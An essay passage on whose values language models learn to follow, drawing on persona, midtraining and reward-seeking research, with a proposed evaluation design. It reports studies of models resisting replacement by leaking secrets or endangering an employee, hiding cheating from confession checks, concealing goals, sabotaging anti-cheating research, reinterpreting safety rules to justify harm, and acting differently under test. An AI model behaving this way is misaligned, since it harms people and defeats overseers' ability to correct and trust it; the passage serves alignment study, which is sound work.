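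The AI also has more evidence of what authors want, which makes them easier to serve but doesn't make them more deserving. Suppose the ten people who wrote most of the letters about the plain have since moved away, and a tenant who never wrote to the newspaper lives there with her children. If the AI follows the authors' preferences, the ten who left decide whether her home floods, even though she has more at stake than any of them.

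Users' claims are stronger in some matters than in others. Someone who asks for a translation can reasonably expect the AI to follow her wishes and ignore those of a novelist whose books helped to train it. If she asks for help draining her neighbour's field, the neighbour's claim matters too. So there may be no single set of people whose preferences should guide everything an AI does.

For decisions that affect everyone, the natural base is everyone alive, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. But larger groups agree about less. Korinek and Balwit point out that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking, short of letting one person dictate it. They suggest that an AI should respect the partial ranking on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, nearly all the townspeople might prefer repairing the old wall to either flooding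 the plain or draining the whole coast, but disagree about which of those two is worse. The AI should then repair the wall if it can. If it can't, the partial ranking doesn't settle what to do, and people need some political process to decide.

Developers could avoid this difficulty by giving a hypothetical humanity a complete set of preferences, but they would then have settled the disagreement themselves. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar danger when a perfect altruist runs an AI for society's benefit. If the altruist misjudges what people want, or people change their minds, the altruist becomes a dictator unless a democratic process can correct the mistake. An AI that serves a model of humanity carries the same risk unless living people can overrule the model.

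## Checking whose values a trained language model follows

Developers train today's language models to predict text, then train them further to act as assistants. The models end up with whatever preferences this training produces. Developers don't define "the authors" and have the model search for whoever fits, so even after deciding whose preferences should count, they still have to check that the model follows those preferences.

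### How predicting words leads to an author

In pre-training, the first stage, the model takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. Different people would continue the same text differently, so a model predicts better if it can infer what kind of person is writing.

Suppose a letter about the marsh could equally well come from a birdwatcher or a farmer. Its second sentence mentions lapwings, which a birdwatcher is four times as likely to do, so the odds are now 4 to 1. A birdwatcher would go on to ask the council to spare the marsh with probability 0.9, and a farmer with probability 0.2. A good prediction combines the two:

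P(next | text) = Σ_a P(a | text) × P(next | a, text) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

where a is a possible writer. Nobody programs this formula into the model, but a model that predicts well has to produce roughly the same numbers.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants, and what the story's implied author intends. Linda and David never existed, and the writer need not have existed either. For example, if someone asks for a letter to the editor from an octopus who objects to the sea wall, a model will write one by combining what people have written about octopuses with the way people complain to newspapers.

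An inferred writer is therefore a hypothetical person, even when the text is Ana's and the inference is good. Predicting Ana's text also doesn't require the model to pursue what she wants. If it gives a high probability to "dry" as the next word of her letter, its training score depends on whether she wrote "dry", not on whether the plain stays dry. It can predict Ben's letters in favour of flooding just as well, and it couldn't satisfy both him and Ana. Pre-training doesn't settle whose preferences the system will follow once developers put it to use.

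### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's Claude models, think the second stage settles that question by selecting a character. In post-training, developers reinforce the responses they prefer in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to the persona selection model, this refines one of the many characters the AI learned to simulate in pre-training, and that character's traits largely determine what the AI does. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response.

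This explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained models to put security holes into code that users had asked for in good faith, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would write it too. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Researchers also found that the internal feature of GPT-4o that most strongly controls the insecure-code effect is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

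If this is right, the assistant behaves like a hypothetical person whom the developers picked out by example, rather than directly following Ana or the developers. That person's traits come from what many people wrote about real and imaginary characters. A kind Assistant might well take Ana's wishes into account, but it would do so because she lives on the plain, not because she wrote some of the training data.

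The character can even have goals that the authors wrote about to warn against them. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. It is, however, a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so a model can learn a goal from text whose authors wanted the opposite.

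### The actress who predicts drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that predicting people doesn't make a system resemble them. In its example, an excellent actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so training that rewards accurate predictions would tend to keep her sober. People sometimes predict another person's anger by feeling a little angry themselves, but that works because human brains are alike. A language model starts out nothing like a human brain, so it can't use this shortcut. The supplement concludes that a model trained on humanity's kindest words would give a moving performance, but that whatever produced the performance would be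 unknown and not very human.

This is a good argument about prediction, and Marks and colleagues could accept it, because they too distinguish the model from the character it simulates. The disagreement is about what drives behaviour after post-training, especially whether anything besides the character has goals. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. At the other, the model is a kind of simulation engine, and all the goals belong to the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure which is closer to the truth.

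They report observations on both sides. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, which isn't what one would expect of a system that always pursues its own goals. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water. Asked to complete the *user's* sentence about how the coin had landed, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training gave near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences, or those of something that shares them, affected words that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

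For developers, the disagreement matters most in situations unlike training. An actress who never drops her part would protect the plain as reliably as a real friend of Ana's, whatever she felt, but one with plans of her own might stop just when Ana needed her.

Others doubt that the character survives heavy training on tasks with automatic scores, such as mathematics and programming. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes a conflict between a model's persona and "a bundle of miscellaneous habits" that presumably helped in training but no longer help anyone. A critic replied that this is factually wrong and predicts newer models badly. A commenter on *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) describes the difficulty as a failed inductive step, because nobody knows how to make an agent smarter without breaking some of the properties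 that made the weaker one safe. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could weaken one of their main reasons for trusting the model as a guide, though they hadn't noticed it getting worse during 2025.

### Same choices, different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can control which values a model infers from a set of choices. They added a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model reads machine-written documents about its specification, the text that describes how it should behave.

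In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like cheap things or American things, or might just like those cheeses. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. After the fine-tuning, the first copy's answers favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second copy's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions.

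As with the two models of Ana, more than one explanation fitted every answer, and the model learned whichever one the researchers had put in the documents. Its values were therefore those of whoever wrote the specification. If a real person had supplied the cheese preferences and had chosen by price, a developer who wrongly attributed those choices to patriotism could have trained a patriotic model. More cheese ratings from the same person wouldn't have exposed the error.

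A second experiment was more realistic. The model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why fear of termination leads to bad judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Documents about it, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions as follows:

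| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for similar results. On Qwen3-32B, though, training on written-out reasoning caught up with up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, and both methods got close to zero.

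These results are good evidence that the method changes behaviour, but they are weaker evidence than the cheese example of whose values the models learned. The researchers' specification forbids endangering an employee, and almost anyone who contributed to the original training text would forbid it too, so a model would get the same score whether it followed the specification or the contributors' values.

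### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, tests whether models behave like the AIs in their training text. Some of its machine-written documents describe AIs choosing between a safe action and a harmful one. Others are stories about a virtuous entity with a special label. The researchers then prompt the model to act as that entity, in effect inventing a person for it to follow. Models behaved worse when trained on more text about bad AIs and better when trained on more text about good ones. The misalignment rate usually reached its final level early in midtraining.

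In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger trial with the same documents. Korbak and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, in three separate runs. The first run used 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or words and parts of words) in which AIs choose the safe action. The second used the same number of documents in which AIs choose the harmful action, and the third skipped this stage. All three runs then continued with training on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that the effect of the documents would be easier to see.

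On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the runs ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found (about 75 percent aligned answers against 60). The two runs trained on the documents scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. The run trained on documents about safe AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the run trained on documents about harmful AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three runs' averages did not differ significantly.

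If the models had taken on the values of the AIs in the documents, the first two runs should have continued to differ. But in conversation, both did at least as well as the run trained without any of the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model. It also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that other kinds of document might work better.

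This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who trained a model on documents explaining its own principles before training it on examples of those principles in use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) surveys further studies with mixed results. In one, the effects lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. In another, they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. Developers who use such documents to tell a model whose values to follow would have to check after every later stage of training that it still follows them.

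### Values that change together

Even a developer who trains a model on a single value may change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each value, in one version with 5,000 examples of responses that express the value, and in another with 4,000 pairs of better and worse responses. (Public data had enough pairs for only 49 of the values.)

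To test the results, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be a model's score on value v₂, from 0 to 1, before training on value v₁, and let a′ be its score afterwards. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

For example, if training a model to be frank lowered its score for tact from 0.6 to 0.45, G would be −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

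Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it responds in line with each value, and reached 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, so much remains unexplained. People who write a list of values for an AI mostly work from descriptions, so they have a very poor guide to what else a model will learn along with each value.

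The base models also represented the similarities among the 66 values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. Different organisations built the two model families, so one explanation is that the pattern comes from the kinds of text both were trained on. In that case, developers choose which value to train, but the people who wrote the training text influence which other values come with it, and they wouldn't necessarily approve of the result.

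### When a machine wrote the text

One document in OpenAI's trial is a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and doesn't report it. A language model wrote the feature on instructions from researchers, and the events never happened, but a reader would infer that the writer was a science journalist. "Whoever wrote this" could mean the model, the researchers, the people whose writing trained the model, or the imaginary journalist.

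Developers could apply the narrower test suggested for Ana's letters and ask who could have changed the words by choosing differently. The researchers had the most influence on the story because they decided how it ended, and they reversed the ending whenever they wanted a document for the other half of the collection. Each of the millions of people whose writing trained the model had hardly any effect on this story. Replacing human text with machine-written text therefore transfers influence from authors to developers, even if the new text sounds just like the old.

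Machine-written text can also multiply mistakes about real people. Suppose a model reads 100 letters by Ana and wrongly concludes that she would approve any scheme with room for more than 50 houses. It then writes 900 letters in her style defending that view. A second model that treats all 1,000 letters as equally good evidence will find the view in nine-tenths of them. The extra letters contain no new information about Ana, because nobody consulted her again.

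Later models also learn from what earlier assistants wrote. Marks and colleagues suggest that each generation may add to a shared concept of what an AI assistant is. If developers did not shape a model's emotional expressions in post-training, the model would probably imitate expressions common in the pre-training text, especially those of earlier assistants. One company's decisions about its assistant may therefore affect the training data for another's.

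Marks and colleagues want models to be comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory, and working alongside many copies of themselves. People have written very little about characters like that, so Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about them to the training data. Someone has to invent those characters, so on these questions a developer has to use a hypothetical person.

### Goals about the world and goals about the episode

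A trained model may have learned to care about its score rather than about any person. Reinforcement learning scores the model separately on each episode, meaning a single task from start to finish. If Ana gives the scores, a model that wants a high score on the current episode only needs her to believe that the plain is dry. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this the classic case and argues that several similar motives are just as plausible.

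*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* compares that model with one that also wants high scores for its other copies. The wider goal may come naturally at first, because people usually write about an AI by the model's name, as if it were one individual, and because developers train for a consistent character. On the second point, the post quotes the phrase "a stable foundation of identity" from Claude's constitution. But a model with the wider goal can lose points when episodes affect one another. For example, if developers ask it in a separate episode to confess any cheating, it may hide a trick so that its copies can keep using it, and lose the points for honesty. Training might then narrow its goal, or might teach it to conceal the wider one until later. Assuming that a near-future AI is one of three types, the post estimates a 55 percent chance that it has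 the narrow goal, 25 percent that it has the wider goal and conceals it, and 20 percent that it has the wider goal and doesn't conceal it.

Alex Meinke objects to the arguments for expecting a narrow goal. He calls such a goal indexical because it is about *this* episode. ("The people who made my data" is also indexical, but it refers to people outside the episode.) He argues that pre-training could just as well favour goals that refer to something in the real world. As mild evidence, he mentions a model that had learned to value reward and aimed to sabotage research against cheating so that its future copies would have an easier time. The post on episodes cites the same kind of behaviour as weak evidence, because researchers had built that model specifically to cheat. Meinke finds it plausible that training several agents together encourages narrow goals. But developers now often train one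 agent to give parts of a task to copies of itself, or to continue from a summary of its own earlier work, and he expects this to discourage narrow goals more strongly.

If Meinke is right, a model can more easily have a lasting goal about its actual authors, but it can just as easily have one about reward, which none of those authors wants. What the model counts as itself also matters. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI could coherently identify with a single running instance, with the model or with the persona, and that different models tend towards different choices. "The people who made me" might then mean, respectively, the user who opened the conversation, the people behind the training data and the training, or whoever wrote the character.

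A model that seeks reward could also end up following a hypothetical judge. Meinke thinks it might behave perfectly well in an unfamiliar situation if it asked itself what a hypothetical good scoring system would reward there. But others could propose judges too. Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* considers three who might promise to reward the AI later for what it does now: a hostile country, a misaligned AI that has taken over, and developers who will review its past actions with the help of a future superintelligence. It says such promises are "worryingly likely" to work.

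### Whose judgement a written specification invokes

Developers can also name a judge in writing. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. According to Li and colleagues, some of the differences between the two reflect a choice between teaching a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then brings out. A specification may still fail to capture what its writers meant, so AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists the written goals and the developers' intended goals as separate possibilities for what an AI might learn.

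Anyone who wants to know whose judgement such a document relies on can sort its clauses. The three clauses here are invented examples:

| Clause | Whose judgement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published decisions of the safety board. | A board that can meet and vote | Actual |
| Do only what a thoughtful person would approve of. | Nobody in particular | Hypothetical |
| Do what the safety board would decide if it knew all the facts. | The same board, better informed | Actual people, hypothetical conditions |

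Suppose the board approves a plan to flood the plain, and a thoughtful person would refuse. A document that tells the model to follow both the board and a thoughtful person needs a third clause saying which takes priority. If the board does, the model's behaviour is easier to predict and the townspeople know whom to complain to, but the model will obey a corrupt board. If the thoughtful person does, the model has to decide what such a person would think, so in practice its own opinion overrules the board. A compromise is to let the model refuse when a thoughtful person would, but never work against the board. If the document doesn't set a priority, training will determine it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

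A clear order may not be enough either, because models can reinterpret their instructions to justify violating them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. Given only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12 percent, and adding an explanation of each rule reduced it to 2 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. A developer who gives the board the last word would therefore benefit from explaining why.

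OpenAI's trial included a test that prompts the model on particular clauses of the Model Spec and checks whether each response complies. This is useful, but in most cases the board and the thoughtful person would agree, so compliance in those cases doesn't show whose judgement the model followed.

### A test that separates actual from hypothetical authors

To find out whose values a model follows, developers need cases where the actual and hypothetical authors would give different answers. The following design is an illustration with invented numbers.

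Fifty townspeople answer questions about schemes for the marsh, and the developers train a model on the answers. The developers also fit a simple predictor to the same answers, and this predictor serves as the inferred author. They then ask the townspeople about new schemes, keep these answers out of the training data, and select 200 cases in which the predictor gets the person's answer wrong. They instruct the model to follow the people who wrote its training answers and give it a list of their names. (Whether the model's own words refer to those people is a separate dispute.) The model must either approve or reject each scheme, as in Liu and colleagues' scenarios, so every decision matches either the real person or the inferred one.

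Suppose the model sides with the real person in only 25 percent of cases. It may be following the inferred author, or it may be trying to follow the real one and guessing badly. To tell these apart, the developers repeat the test and show the model a signed note with the real person's answer. In a third round, the same answer comes in a note signed by somebody who contributed nothing to the data. Three models might score as follows:

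| Share of decisions that match the real author | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Note from the real author | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Same note from someone else | 30% | 30% | 95% |

Model 1's target was the actual authors' preferences, and it corrected its mistake when given more information. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the author's note closed (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 93 percent of the gap. Model 2 keeps following the author it inferred, and the note closed only 7 percent of the gap. Model 3 follows whichever note is latest, and without the third round its results would look exactly like Model 1's.

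With 200 independent cases, a score of 25 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or more if many cases come from the same few people. The developers should run the test after all other training, since the differences in OpenAI's trial shrank with distance from the documents. They should also mix the cases into ordinary work, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

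The same design works for hypothetical conditions. If the model is supposed to follow the townspeople as they would be with better information, the developers can give some of them the engineers' report on the sea wall, ask them again a week later, and select the cases in which they changed their minds. Nobody can collect new answers from authors who have died, but the developers can keep some of their letters out of the training data and use the opinions in those letters instead.
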